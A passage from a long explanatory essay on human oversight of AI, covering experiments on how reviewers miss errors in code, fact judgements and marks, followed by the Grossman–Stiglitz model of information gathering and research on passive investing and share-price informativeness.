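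Few of these people were deferring in the strict sense, since in over 90% of attempts they did more than the study required. Even so, they resolved the defect in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%). A company that logged its reviewers' activity would see plenty of it in most of the failures. Asking reviewers how sure they were would not have helped either, because participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect survived. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

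This experiment comes closest to testing premise 1 through the order of its tasks. When a silent defect came right after an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to reassure them again. But those 11 attempts came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The agent was also not usually right, since its first version was faulty in four of the six tasks.

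### Working less and still overruling the AI

So far people have trusted AI too much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) found that people can also trust it too little while putting in less work.

The researchers asked 1,501 US adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Each person judged 30 statements and, for each one, saw an estimate of the probability that it was true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. The researchers calibrated the estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true, and they explained this to the participants. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and greater accuracy also improved their chance of winning $20.

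The method rests on a curve, V(x), which gives the probability that a person who sees the AI estimate x classifies the statement correctly. Someone who followed the AI would be right with probability x if x is above one half and 1 − x if it is below. The person adds something where V(x) is higher than this, and would have done better to follow the AI where it is lower.

When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 percentage points better than the AI alone. When its estimate was above 69% or below 33%, they did worse than the AI alone. In a later test, for example, people who saw an estimate of 81% were right 78% of the time. People overruled the AI too often, mainly because they overrated their own information. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by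 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

Yet people also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave the statement a 50% chance of being true. This is more direct evidence for premise 1 than any of the studies above, because the AI's stated reliability varied from item to item and the same people put in less effort when it was higher.

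The two findings are compatible because a person can overrule an AI without checking it, for example by skipping the web search and going with a hunch. In this experiment, overconfidence was worst among people who said they had used no outside source. Their objections would look like independent judgment in a log, but an overseer learns little from objections made without checking, as with the random rejections in the previous section.

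Spending less time on confident answers is also partly sensible. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes a family of models in which people look at something when they expect it to be worth the effort. Searching is most useful when the AI gives a statement a 50% chance of being true, and much less useful at 95%. The measured damage was also small. Showing people the AI's estimates cut their average time from about 48 to 45 seconds and hardly changed the quality of their own information overall. The exception was statements the AI rated as very probably false, where the chance that a person's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

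Agarwal and colleagues derived a policy from the curve, under which the system decides by itself when the AI's estimate is below 0.33 or above 0.69 and passes the cases in between to a person, along with the estimate. They tested this policy and four alternatives on another 2,000 people.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |
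| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three coarse estimates | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see its exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without its estimate | 68.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI improved accuracy more than having them work together. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate for the rest raised accuracy across all statements by only 0.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also calculated that if the AI were GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access, the share of statements going to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the accuracy people add over full automation would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4.

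The experiment is good evidence that this policy gets more statements right. For oversight, though, it leaves a gap, because nobody checks the confident answers and so every confident error gets through. The policy also depends on calibration, which the researchers achieved by comparing the AI's estimates with known answers. A company using such a system on new material would need a continuing supply of known answers, including for the cases people no longer check, to tell whether answers given 95% confidence were still right 95% of the time.

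Experts can also under-respond to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated the predictions as independent of their own information when they were not. As a result, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The later paper compares radiologists and online participants on one scale, where the correct weight for each source is 1 if the sources are independent. The radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI and 0.87 to their own information. The online participants gave 0.8 to the AI and 1.6 to their own information.

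This is hard to reconcile with the mammography study, in which radiologists mostly went along with wrong suggestions. The form of the advice may explain some of the difference, because someone can adopt a suggested category as their answer but still has to interpret a probability. The ten correct suggestions in a row at the start of the mammography study may also have contributed. Neither study tested these explanations.

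### The same wrong mark under two labels

An experiment on teachers isolates the effect of believing that a judgement came from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong. It was too harsh in one version, where the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where it deserved 2. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. They then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

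When the mark was too harsh, teachers deferred to it more if they thought it came from an AI. They ended up 1.58 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.38 points for teachers who thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Megalokonomou said of AI marks in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

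The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers what they thought of the marker only after the teachers had given their own mark, then used the answers to estimate why the label mattered. In those estimates, the label mattered mainly because it changed how able teachers thought the marker was. But teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a human colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh. Teachers may forgive a strict algorithm more than a lenient one without thinking highly of either.

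The label also mattered less than the mark itself. The harsh 5 was 3 points below the fair mark, and on average the teachers closed only about half of that gap, whichever label they saw, although they had a list showing that four of the five answers were right. Some may have had their own views about what the work deserved. Even so, much of what looks like deference to AI in other experiments may be deference to whatever answer people see first.

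### What separates the cases

Reliability affects checking in the direction premise 1 predicts. People spent less time on a statement when the AI was more certain, and they missed more targets when targets were rarer. But checking does not decline smoothly as reliability rises. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and count each error heavily against it. An AI that makes occasional obvious mistakes might therefore get more scrutiny than its reliability warrants, while one that makes only subtle mistakes might get much less.

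Higher stakes lead people to check more. Payment made people consult the AI less and get more answers right, and several programmers said they would have checked code more carefully if it had mattered. But the payments were tiny, and people with AI still caught far fewer errors than people without it would have avoided. These results don't show how much a reviewer would check when a job or a patient's health is at risk.

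Knowing the subject helps people catch an AI's errors, but experience with AI does not seem to help. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. In the study of teachers, the AI label clearly affected those who were younger, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and had little effect on the others, although the differences between these groups were uncertain. Professionals are not always better at spotting errors. The trade publication DHInsights reported on an experiment in which doctors were no better than lay people at spotting an AI's errors in classifying patients.

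People start checking again when failures are visible. Participants readily noticed the obvious defects, which made tests fail. The teachers' list shows that having the relevant facts in view is not enough to prompt checking. People seem to need a signal that something is wrong before they use the facts they have, and an AI that is usually right produces few such signals.

All of these experiments used errors that researchers had planted, or tasks they had chosen because the AI or the person would often fail. That is the only practical way to measure a catch rate in a short experiment, but it doesn't measure deference in ordinary use. The deferring share depends on how often people approve real work unread over many weeks, when they have deadlines, colleagues and some knowledge of the AI's record. Laboratory experiments could overstate this share because participants have little to lose by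 being careless, or understate it because participants know they are being studied. The programmers even wore glasses that tracked their gaze. None of the experiments followed people for months as they used an AI that was right 98% of the time, which is the engineer's situation after several hundred good approvals. The evidence supports a modest form of premise 1, in which people put less effort into checking as an AI appears more reliable, but no one has measured how close to zero that effort falls in a real workplace.

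## Grossman and Stiglitz: why someone must be paid to gather information

The decline in checking could still stop on its own if checking became more rewarding as fewer people did it. In theory, this happens in financial markets, where studying companies becomes more profitable as fewer investors do it.

The theory starts from a paradox. If share prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out about every company, an investor who spent a month studying a company would learn nothing she couldn't have learned immediately from its share price. She would stop studying companies, and so would everyone else. But then prices would reflect nothing, and a month of study would be very profitable again.

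Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), built a model in which the market settles between these extremes. Prices reflect only part of what the best-informed investors know, and the rest is just valuable enough to cover what those investors spend on gathering information. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". They were replying to economists such as Eugene Fama, who held that prices always fully reflect available information. *100 Years of the American Economic Review* (Arrow, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) lists their article among the top 20 from that journal's first century.

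### Shares in an orchard

The model has two assets. One is safe, and for simplicity assume that it just returns the money put into it. The other is risky, and it may help to picture it as a share in this year's profit from an orchard. The return on one share is

u = θ + ε.

θ (theta) is the part that people can find out in advance, here by paying for a survey of the blossom. ε (epsilon) is the part that nobody can know, such as the summer weather. The two are unrelated, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

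The survey costs c. Informed traders, a proportion λ (lambda) of the total, pay for it and learn θ. The rest, the uninformed traders, see only the share price, P.

All traders dislike risk equally, and *a* measures how much. An informed trader buys (θ − P)/(*a* × Var(ε)) shares, where Var(ε) is the variance of the unknowable part of the return. She buys more when the survey is good compared with the price, and less when she is more cautious or the weather matters more. An uninformed trader follows the same rule, but he replaces θ with his best estimate of the return given the price, and uses a larger variance because he is less certain of the return.

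The number of shares for sale also varies for reasons unrelated to the orchard. One owner may sell because her roof needs replacing, while another holds on because he has just inherited money. Economists call this noise. Traders who haven't bought the survey can't see how much of it there is.

### What the price gives away

When the survey points to a good crop, informed traders buy and push the price up. The uninformed traders have learned from years of watching the market how prices and profits usually go together, so they take a high price as a sign of a good crop. But the price is also high in years when few owners need cash, and the uninformed traders can't tell the two cases apart.

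Grossman and Stiglitz show that watching the price is equivalent to seeing a blurred version of the survey,

w = θ − (a × Var(ε)/λ)(x − x̄),

where x is the number of shares for sale per trader and x̄ is its average. Everything after θ is blur. The blur is larger when few traders are informed, because their purchases are then small compared with the ups and downs in supply. It is smaller when informed traders buy and sell boldly, either because they don't mind risk or because little is left to the weather.

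Price informativeness, ρ², is the squared correlation between the price and θ. It measures how much of the informed traders' knowledge other people can read from the price, not how well the price predicts profits. It is 1 if the price reveals the survey exactly and 0 if it reveals nothing. The formula is ρ² = 1/(1 + m), where m is the variance of the blur divided by the variance of θ. If the weather accounts for half of the variation in profits, even a perfectly informative price leaves that half unexplained.

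### How many traders buy the survey

Each trader decides whether the survey is worth its cost, which depends on how many others have bought it. As more traders become informed, the advantage of being informed shrinks for two reasons. The price reveals more of the survey's findings to those who didn't buy it, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed people to trade with. The market is in equilibrium when informed traders, after paying for the survey, do exactly as well as uninformed ones. If they did better, more traders would buy the survey, and if they did worse, fewer would.

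In the model this happens when

Var(u | P)/Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac).

The fraction is the variance of the return for a trader who knows only the price, divided by the variance for a trader who has read the survey. It measures how much more uncertain the uninformed trader is.

An informed trader is unsure only about the weather, so she faces a variance of Var(ε). An uninformed trader is also unsure about whatever the price hides of the survey, so he faces Var(ε) + (1 − ρ²)Var(θ). Let n be Var(θ)/Var(ε), which is large when the survey reveals most of what there is to know. Dividing one variance by the other turns the condition into 1 + n(1 − ρ²) = e^(2ac), and rearranging gives the main result:

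1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

The share of the survey's information that stays hidden depends only on the survey's cost and quality and the traders' dislike of risk, not on the amount of noise.

### The numbers

Let one unit of money be $1,000, and set a = 1 and c = 0.05, so the survey costs $50. With this much risk aversion, a trader would pay $500 to avoid a risk that typically raises or lowers her wealth by $1,000. Let θ and ε each have a variance of 1, and let the supply of shares per trader have a standard deviation of 0.1.

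Then e^(2ac) is about 1.105 and n is 1, so 10.5% of the survey's information stays hidden and informativeness is 0.895. Informativeness is at that level when about 29% of traders are informed. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change from the starting point | Informativeness (ρ²) | Informed share (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.895 | 29% |
| Supply noise has twice the variance | 0.895 | 41% |
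| The survey costs half as much | 0.949 | 43% |
| Traders are twice as risk-averse | 0.779 | 38% |
| The survey reveals more (n = 10, same total variance) | 0.989 | 13% |
| The survey reveals less (n = 0.2, same total variance) | 0.474 | 27% |

Doubling the noise ultimately leaves the price exactly as informative as before, which Grossman and Stiglitz call remarkable. If the informed share stayed at 29%, informativeness would fall to about 0.81. But the survey would then be worth about $87 to a trader who had not bought it, well above its $50 cost, so more traders would buy it until informativeness returned to its original level.

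A better survey has nearly the opposite effect. When n rises to 10, little depends on the weather, so informed traders face less risk and take much larger positions. A few of them can move the price a long way, and the other traders learn almost everything from the price. Most traders then have no reason to pay for the survey. But a better survey doesn't always reduce the informed share. With these numbers, the share rises with n to a peak of 32% at about n = 0.45, then falls.

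The informed share is therefore a poor guide to how informative the price is. With the less revealing survey, almost as many traders are informed as at the starting point, but the price conveys about half as much of what they know. When traders become more risk-averse, the informed share rises but the price becomes less informative, because each informed trader trades less on what she knows. In that case, a regulator who counted informed traders would wrongly conclude that the price had become more informative.

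### Who pays the informed traders

By the same equations, a trader would pay at most ln(1 + n(1 − ρ²))/(2a) for the survey. At the starting values, this limit depends on how many other traders already have the survey.

| Informed share | Informativeness | Value of the survey to one trader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $347 |
| 5% | 0.200 | $294 |
| 15% | 0.692 | $134 |
| 29% | 0.895 | $50 |
| 60% | 0.973 | $13 |
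| 100% | 0.990 | $5 |

Suppose half of the informed traders retire and the informed share drops to 15%. A survey that costs $50 is now worth $134, so other people start buying it, and the informed share climbs back to 29%. This happens even if nobody notices or cares that prices have become less accurate, because buyers only need to see that the survey is profitable.

The money comes from the other traders. Informed traders tend to buy shares when they are underpriced and sell them when they are overpriced, so the people who trade with them do worse on average. These people include uninformed traders and the owners who sell to pay for a roof. In equilibrium, the informed traders' extra gain is worth $50 to each of them, which just covers the cost of the survey.

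The correction depends on that gain, because scarcity raises the reward for gathering information only if the person who gathers it can profit from it at someone else's expense. If the law required informed traders to publish the survey before they traded, everyone would use it and the buyers would be $50 poorer than their neighbours. Fewer people would then buy it, even if the market badly needed the information.

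The correction brings informativeness back only to the level that the cost of the survey supports, which may not be high. If the survey cost $100 instead of $50, informativeness would settle at 0.779, with only 19% of traders informed. If it cost more than $347, nobody would buy it even if nobody else had, and traders could learn nothing about the crop from the market price.

### Why the model breaks down without noise

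If the supply of shares never varies, the price reveals the survey's result exactly as soon as any proportion of traders, however small, has bought the survey. Each of those traders could learn the same thing from the price without paying for the survey, so they all cancel. But when nobody is informed, the price reveals nothing, and a survey that costs $50 is worth $347, so someone would buy it. The market therefore has no equilibrium, with or without informed traders.

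The exception is when the survey is so expensive that nobody would want it even then, in which case the market settles with everyone uninformed. Without noise, there is no equilibrium if e^(ac) is less than √(1 + n). Here the two values are about 1.05 and 1.41, so there is no equilibrium.

The same breakdown happens if there is noise but the survey reveals the return perfectly. An informed trader would then face no risk, and her purchases would respond so strongly to the survey's result that the price would reveal it.

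A market with very little noise behaves quite differently from one with none. If the standard deviation of supply fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the informed share would fall from 29% to 2.9%, and another tenfold fall would take it to 0.3%, but informativeness would stay at 0.895. Trading would also shrink towards zero. People in this model trade largely because their beliefs differ, and those beliefs become almost identical when nearly everyone is informed or nearly everyone is uninformed. In practice the market would probably close before the noise reached zero, because there would be too little trade to cover the cost of running it.

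Later economists have found several ways around the breakdown. In Muendler's *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (2005), the breakdown depends on there being infinitely many traders, each too small to affect the price. If the number of traders is finite, a trader who buys the survey knows that her own trading will reveal its result, so she can't profit from keeping it secret. A market in which nobody buys the survey can therefore be stable. Muendler also shows that one trader may still buy the survey if it helps her decide how much to save, in which case everyone else learns the result for free.

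Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, instead lets traders value the asset differently. The price can then be informative without removing traders' incentive to study the asset, as long as their valuations are not too closely correlated. In the orchard, a cider maker and a greengrocer might care about different things in the crop, so each would still have something of their own to find out.

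The newest challenge to Grossman and Stiglitz concerns their assumption that a trader's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth. In *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, Breugem (2026) finds that noise is necessary because of this assumption, known as constant absolute risk aversion. His market has an asset that pays 1 if things go well and 0 if they don't. Three equally wealthy traders might have separate pieces of evidence that together favour a good outcome by 8 to 1. The evidence could be spread evenly, at 2 to 1 each, or one trader could have all of it.

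Before traders learn anything from the price, those with constant absolute risk aversion would produce a price of 0.667 whether the evidence is spread evenly or one trader has all of it, and an observer could work out the total of 8 to 1 from that price. If the traders instead have logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which people take bigger risks as they get richer, the price is the average of their probabilities. That average is 0.667 when the evidence is spread evenly and 0.630 when one trader has all of it. Observers can't recover the total from this price because it also depends on how the evidence is distributed. Breugem's numerical solutions for three groups of traders indicate that prices still don't reveal all the information after traders take account of them, although the paper is marked as preliminary.

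These results make the "impossibility" in the 1980 title look too strong, but they weaken the argument about incentives less. In Vives's and Breugem's markets, traders still pay for information because the price doesn't reveal everything they want to know. Muendler's saver is an exception, since she pays for information that everyone else gets free, but she does so only because it is worth the cost to her alone.

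### What the model assumes

Grossman and Stiglitz set out their general claims as conjectures and proved them only for this example. Arrow and colleagues, who admired the article, noted that it makes "very special assumptions" about the traders. The traders are identical except for the shares they start with. They can all buy the same survey at the same cost, and everyone who buys it learns the same thing. Allowing them to differ in risk aversion doesn't change the results about prices and information. If the survey cost some traders less than others, those who could get it most cheaply would make a profit, and only the last trader to buy it would break even.

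The traders also take the price as given. This is reasonable for someone with a few shares, but a large fund would know that its orders could reveal what it had learned, and would have reason to trade less to hide it.

The result also depends on the model having only one risky asset. If people could also bet on whether the orchard's profit would be above average, uninformed traders would have two prices to learn from. Under fairly weak conditions, they could use both prices to separate the survey from the noise, and the paradox would return. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that markets can settle only because the cost of opening new ones limits their number.

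Perhaps the most generous assumption is that uninformed traders know exactly how far to trust the price. They have seen enough years of prices and profits to learn how the two are related, and that relationship doesn't change. People who rely on an AI can't always count on this, as the film questions in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments showed.

### Whether the market gathers the right amount of information

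Grossman and Stiglitz show that someone will gather information as long as it pays, but they don't show that this is good for society. They acknowledge this limit on their last page and leave the question to future work.

This spending seems wasteful. At the starting values, 29 out of every 100 traders pay $50 each for the same survey, so together they spend $1,450 to learn one number. A single published survey would cost $50. When the noise doubles, traders spend about $2,050, and the price is no more informative than before.

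Nine years earlier, Hirshleifer had argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that information can be worth a lot to one person and nothing to a whole community. A trader who learns early that the crop will fail can sell her shares before the price falls, but her gain is someone else's loss, and the survey doesn't increase the harvest. In Hirshleifer's pure trading economy, it would not be worth paying anything to tell everybody the future at once. Information can benefit the community when people can use it to plan production. If a cider maker sees a high price for orchard shares and orders more barrels in time for the harvest, the survey has contributed to production.

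In *Welfare Effects of the Allocation of Talent to Financial Trading*, Arnold and Zelzner (2020) used the Grossman–Stiglitz model to study how talented people choose between becoming informed traders and starting companies, which produce goods and, in some versions, jobs. In their model, trading tends to attract too many of these people. The model also implies that, under fairly weak conditions, society would be better off with no informed traders. One reason is that more informative prices can hurt entrepreneurs. Founders who sell shares in a new company want to pass its risks on to investors, but if the price already reflects how well the company will do, they bear much of that risk when they sell.

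This is evidence against paying for informative prices for their own sake. It applies less to prices that people use to make decisions, because Arnold and Zelzner leave out the benefit of better decisions. They cite other work in which companies learn from share prices or use them to reward managers, and they accept that such gains could outweigh the costs.

Markets can also gather too little information. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2025), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, identify two side effects that traders ignore. First, when a trader acts on what she knows, the price becomes more useful to everyone else. Nobody pays her for this, so she relies on her own information too little. Second, her information contains mistakes, some of which other traders share because they use the same sources. These mistakes move the price and lead others to hold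 the wrong amount of the asset, so in this respect she relies on her information too much.

Which effect is stronger depends on how precise the information is. When it is fairly imprecise, the benefit to others tends to be stronger, and traders may invest too little in learning. As technology makes information cheaper, they eventually invest too much. Pavan and colleagues show that a government generally can't get traders to both gather and use the right amount of information through taxes or subsidies based only on the price and on how much each person trades. It can achieve both if it can verify how much each trader spends on information, because it can then tax or subsidise that spending directly.

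## Passive investing and how much information prices carry

If Grossman and Stiglitz are right, investors will resume research whenever too many others have given it up. The growth of passive investing tests this on a large scale. A passive investor holds the assets on a published list, called an index, in fixed proportions and studies none of them. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, the best-known American index, buys shares in about 500 large companies at whatever price the market sets, so its savers rely on others to have worked out what those companies are worth.

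Savers have good reason to choose index funds. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *The Rise of Index Investing* (2020), the average index mutual fund for shares charged 0.07% a year in 2019, or $7 on savings of $10,000, while the average actively managed one charged 0.74%, or $74. Most active funds had also done worse than their index over the previous decade, after fees. Each saver is therefore probably better off not checking, like the engineer who approves code without reading it.

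### How much of the market is passive

Index funds owned 0.5% of the S&P 500 by value in 1975, and only 3% of the US stock market in 2001. According to the Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026), their share of the market rose from 11% to 19% in the ten years to the end of 2025, while the share held by actively managed funds fell from 18% to 11%. The institute, which is the fund industry's trade body, describes index funds as "relatively small investors" in the market. Its *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026) reports that they hold 63.8% of the money in funds that invest in American shares. This percentage is much higher because it excludes the 69% of the market that belongs to investors outside such funds, including pension funds, hedge funds and individuals.

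Many of those investors track an index too. Utah's public pension fund, for example, holds shares of the companies in the Russell 1000 index and updates its holdings when the index changes, without paying an index fund. Its regulatory filings list the shares but don't mention the index. Chinco and Sammon (2024), in *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is*, therefore used trading to estimate how much money tracks an index. When a company joins an index, everyone who tracks the index must buy its shares, and most buy in the auction that closes the day's trading. If the company makes up 0.1% of the index and trackers buy $500 million of its shares that day, about $500 billion must be tracking the index.

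One company, Lumentum, moved between two Russell indices in June 2020. Investors usually traded 1.5 million of its shares a day, and Russell index funds needed to trade another 2.5 million. But 12.6 million shares changed hands, so the funds accounted for less than a quarter of the extra trading.

Chinco and Sammon estimate that passive investors owned 33.5% of the US market in 2021, when index funds owned 16%. Sammon said in a 2024 podcast interview (Rational Reminder, *Episode 322*) that adding the indices Vanguard uses would raise the figure to 38.5%. The asset manager Apollo (2024) reports an estimate of 41% for 2020 from another method, but it sells actively managed investments and so has an interest in the answer.

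The 33.5% also includes part of what active managers do. A manager with $100 billion and good ideas for only half of it may hold the index with the rest. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation cites research finding that nearly 35% of the money in active share funds in 2003 was in funds that mostly copied their index, though this had fallen to 12% by 2015. So a fund's label doesn't reliably show whether anybody has studied its shares. Sammon points out that this is also a problem for the theory, because the traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model know how many others are informed, which real investors can't easily find out.

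### Prices before earnings announcements

A college friend of Sammon's had a job driving around rural Massachusetts and counting the recreational vehicles on dealers' lots. An investment manager paid for the counts because they helped predict a manufacturer's sales before the company announced them. If passive investing leads to less research of this kind, share prices should move less before earnings announcements and more on the day of the announcement.

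Sammon tests this in *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness* (*Management Science*, 2025). According to slides for an earlier version (Sammon, 2022), he used US companies' earnings announcements from 1990 to 2018 to measure how much people traded before an announcement, how far the price had already moved, and how much of a year's price volatility fell on the days when earnings came out.

When the price rises on the announcement day, the price measure is the price just before the announcement divided by the price just after, with both expressed relative to the price 22 days earlier.

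| Price change before the announcement | Price change including the announcement day | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +4% | +5% | 0.99 |
| +1% | +5% | 0.96 |
| −1% | +5% | 0.94 |

A score close to 1 means investors had anticipated most of the news. For bad news, Sammon inverts the fraction, so a share that falls 4% beforehand and 5% in total also scores 0.99.

Across companies and years, 15 percentage points more passive ownership was associated with a fall of 0.007 in the score, about half of the average decline between the 1990s and the 2010s. It was also associated with a rise of 5.9 percentage points in the share of volatility on earnings days, about two fifths of the actual increase. The associated fall in trading before announcements was slightly larger than the average decline over the same period.

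Index funds might simply own more of the companies whose earnings are hard to predict. Sammon compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for its size, age and riskiness, among other things, but this can't rule out every such explanation. So he also used two events that change how much of a company index funds own for reasons that should have little to do with its next earnings.

One event is a company's addition to the S&P 500. Sammon compared added companies with others of similar size in the same industry, some already in the index and some outside it, over the five years before and after the addition.

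The other event is a company's move from the Russell 1000, which contains the thousand largest US companies, down to the Russell 2000, which contains the next two thousand. The company goes from being one of the smallest in its index to one of the largest, so it gets a much bigger weight, and funds tracking the Russell 2000 buy more of its shares than funds tracking the Russell 1000 sell. Sammon compared companies that moved down with others close to the boundary that did not move.

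| Comparison | Extra passive ownership | Implied fall in the score per 15 points of passive ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Companies over time | – | 0.007 |
| Joining the S&P 500 | 1.3 points | 0.020 |
| Moving to the Russell 2000 | 1.0 points | 0.014 |

All three comparisons point the same way, which is good evidence that passive ownership causes at least some of the decline. The size of the effect is less certain. Both events changed passive ownership by only about one point, so applying the results to a 15-point rise means extrapolating far beyond the changes observed. The S&P 500 comparison also implies that such a rise would add about 28 points to the share of volatility on earnings days, nearly twice the actual increase.

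Joining the S&P 500 probably changes a company's policies as well as who owns its shares. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2020), in *Does Joining the S&P 500 Index Hurt Firms?*, found that companies that joined between 1997 and 2017 changed their pay, investment and financial policies. They too found that prices became less informative.

In the published version, Sammon estimates that three decades of growth in passive ownership reduced the information in prices before earnings announcements by about a quarter of its average. Announcements vary so much that this drop is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, too small for anyone following a single company to notice. The 2022 analysis of this measure used more than 400,000 observations.

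Sammon attributes this to fewer people studying companies with many passive owners. In the 2022 results, passive ownership that was 15 percentage points higher was associated with about 1.7 fewer analysts' forecasts per company, compared with an average of 8.6. The forecasts were also less accurate. His evidence on downloads of companies' regulatory filings is weaker, because passive ownership was associated with more or fewer downloads depending on which other differences between companies he adjusted for.

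The share prices of companies with many passive owners also responded about twice as much to earnings news. Anyone who could predict the news should therefore have earned more from it, so it is puzzling that more people did not try. This may be partly because betting on announcements also became more expensive. The price of options covering them rose, and Sammon attributes about half of that rise to passive ownership.

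Sammon has become more careful about what the results mean. In 2022 he concluded that passive ownership was making markets less efficient. In the 2024 interview, he called his claim "narrow", since it covers only news about individual companies in the 22 days before they report earnings. He also described ways index funds might make markets more efficient. They lend out their shares, which makes it cheaper to bet against a company when bad news is coming. They let investors trade on news about a whole industry, or bet on one company while protecting themselves against a fall in its industry.

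### How passive ownership could make prices more informative

Buss and Sundaresan (2020) argue in *More Risk, More Information* that companies respond to having passive owners in ways that can make their share prices more informative.

In their model, passive investors hold a company's shares regardless of the risk. Active investors then have fewer shares to hold between them, so each bears less risk and accepts a lower return. The company can raise money more cheaply and invests more in risky projects. Its future earnings become harder to guess, which makes studying them more worthwhile. Active investors therefore gather more precise information, and the share price reflects more of it.

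This works for comparisons between companies, but whether it works for the whole market depends on whom the passive investors replace. If they replace people who did no research, companies invest more and prices become more informative on the whole. If they replace informed investors, most companies' prices become less informative, which is the usual worry.

The data don't show which of these has happened. Active funds' share of the market fell as index funds grew, which suggests that some professional researchers were left with less money to manage, though active funds that mostly copied an index were doing little research anyway. Sammon and Shim (2024) found in *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?* that index funds get most of their extra shares from the companies themselves. When index funds buy 1% of a typical company, the company supplies nearly as many new shares, for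 example by paying its staff in shares. An index fund that buys newly issued shares has not directly replaced another investor.

In an earlier version of the paper, Buss and Sundaresan also grouped more than 23,000 companies in 40 countries by passive ownership, using data from 2000 to 2016. They then tested how well each group's share prices predicted its future earnings. Among US companies, the more passive ownership a group had, the better its share prices predicted earnings one year ahead. Companies with more passive ownership also had more informative prices than others of similar size.

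This is weaker causal evidence than Sammon's index changes, because Buss and Sundaresan compare companies that may differ in many other ways. Their definition of passive is also wider, and includes "quasi-indexers", institutions that hold many shares and trade little. Some of these may do a good deal of research before they buy. By this definition, passive investors held about 35% of the shares in the US group with the most passive ownership.

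### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from interpreting the same fact differently. Liang and Hu (2026) also studied companies that joined the S&P 500, and they too found that stock prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements when companies had more passive owners. They see this as a sign of efficiency because, in their account, passive investors want companies to be open, so managers disclose more and investors react to earnings at once instead of over the following weeks. They found that after companies joined the index, they disclosed more and their stock prices showed less delayed movement.

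Suppose good news eventually raises a share price by 6%. At first, 3 points of the rise come before the announcement, 2 on the day and 1 in the weeks afterwards. After passive ownership grows, 1 point comes before, 5 on the day and none afterwards. Sammon would correctly record a loss of information before the announcement, and Liang and Hu would correctly record a gain after it. An investor who wants to know early how the company is doing learns less from the share price, while one who buys the day after the announcement gets a fairer price than before.

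Other studies cover longer periods and measure how well prices predict companies' later earnings. Buss and Sundaresan cite Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), who found that these predictions had improved overall in the US market, and later research by Farboodi and colleagues, who found that large, growing companies accounted for the improvement. Both these findings and Sammon's can be true. Investors may be better than before at predicting what a carmaker will earn in three years, even if nobody has counted the cars on dealers' lots this month.

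Passive investing could also have done harm even if prices became more informative over time. Computers and data became much cheaper over the same period, so prices might have improved even more without it. Business conditions also affect some measures of price informativeness. *Essays on Index Ownership and Market Microstructure* (Yu, 2026), an unfinished doctoral thesis, shows that index ownership rose fairly steadily from 1993 to 2023, while one such measure fell in recessions and recovered afterwards.

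Economists disagree about how to measure whether prices predict earnings. Sammon says in the interview that one well-known paper tests how well prices predict later business results, while another tests how well results explain prices. Each test makes sense under a different theory, and the two theories can't both be right.

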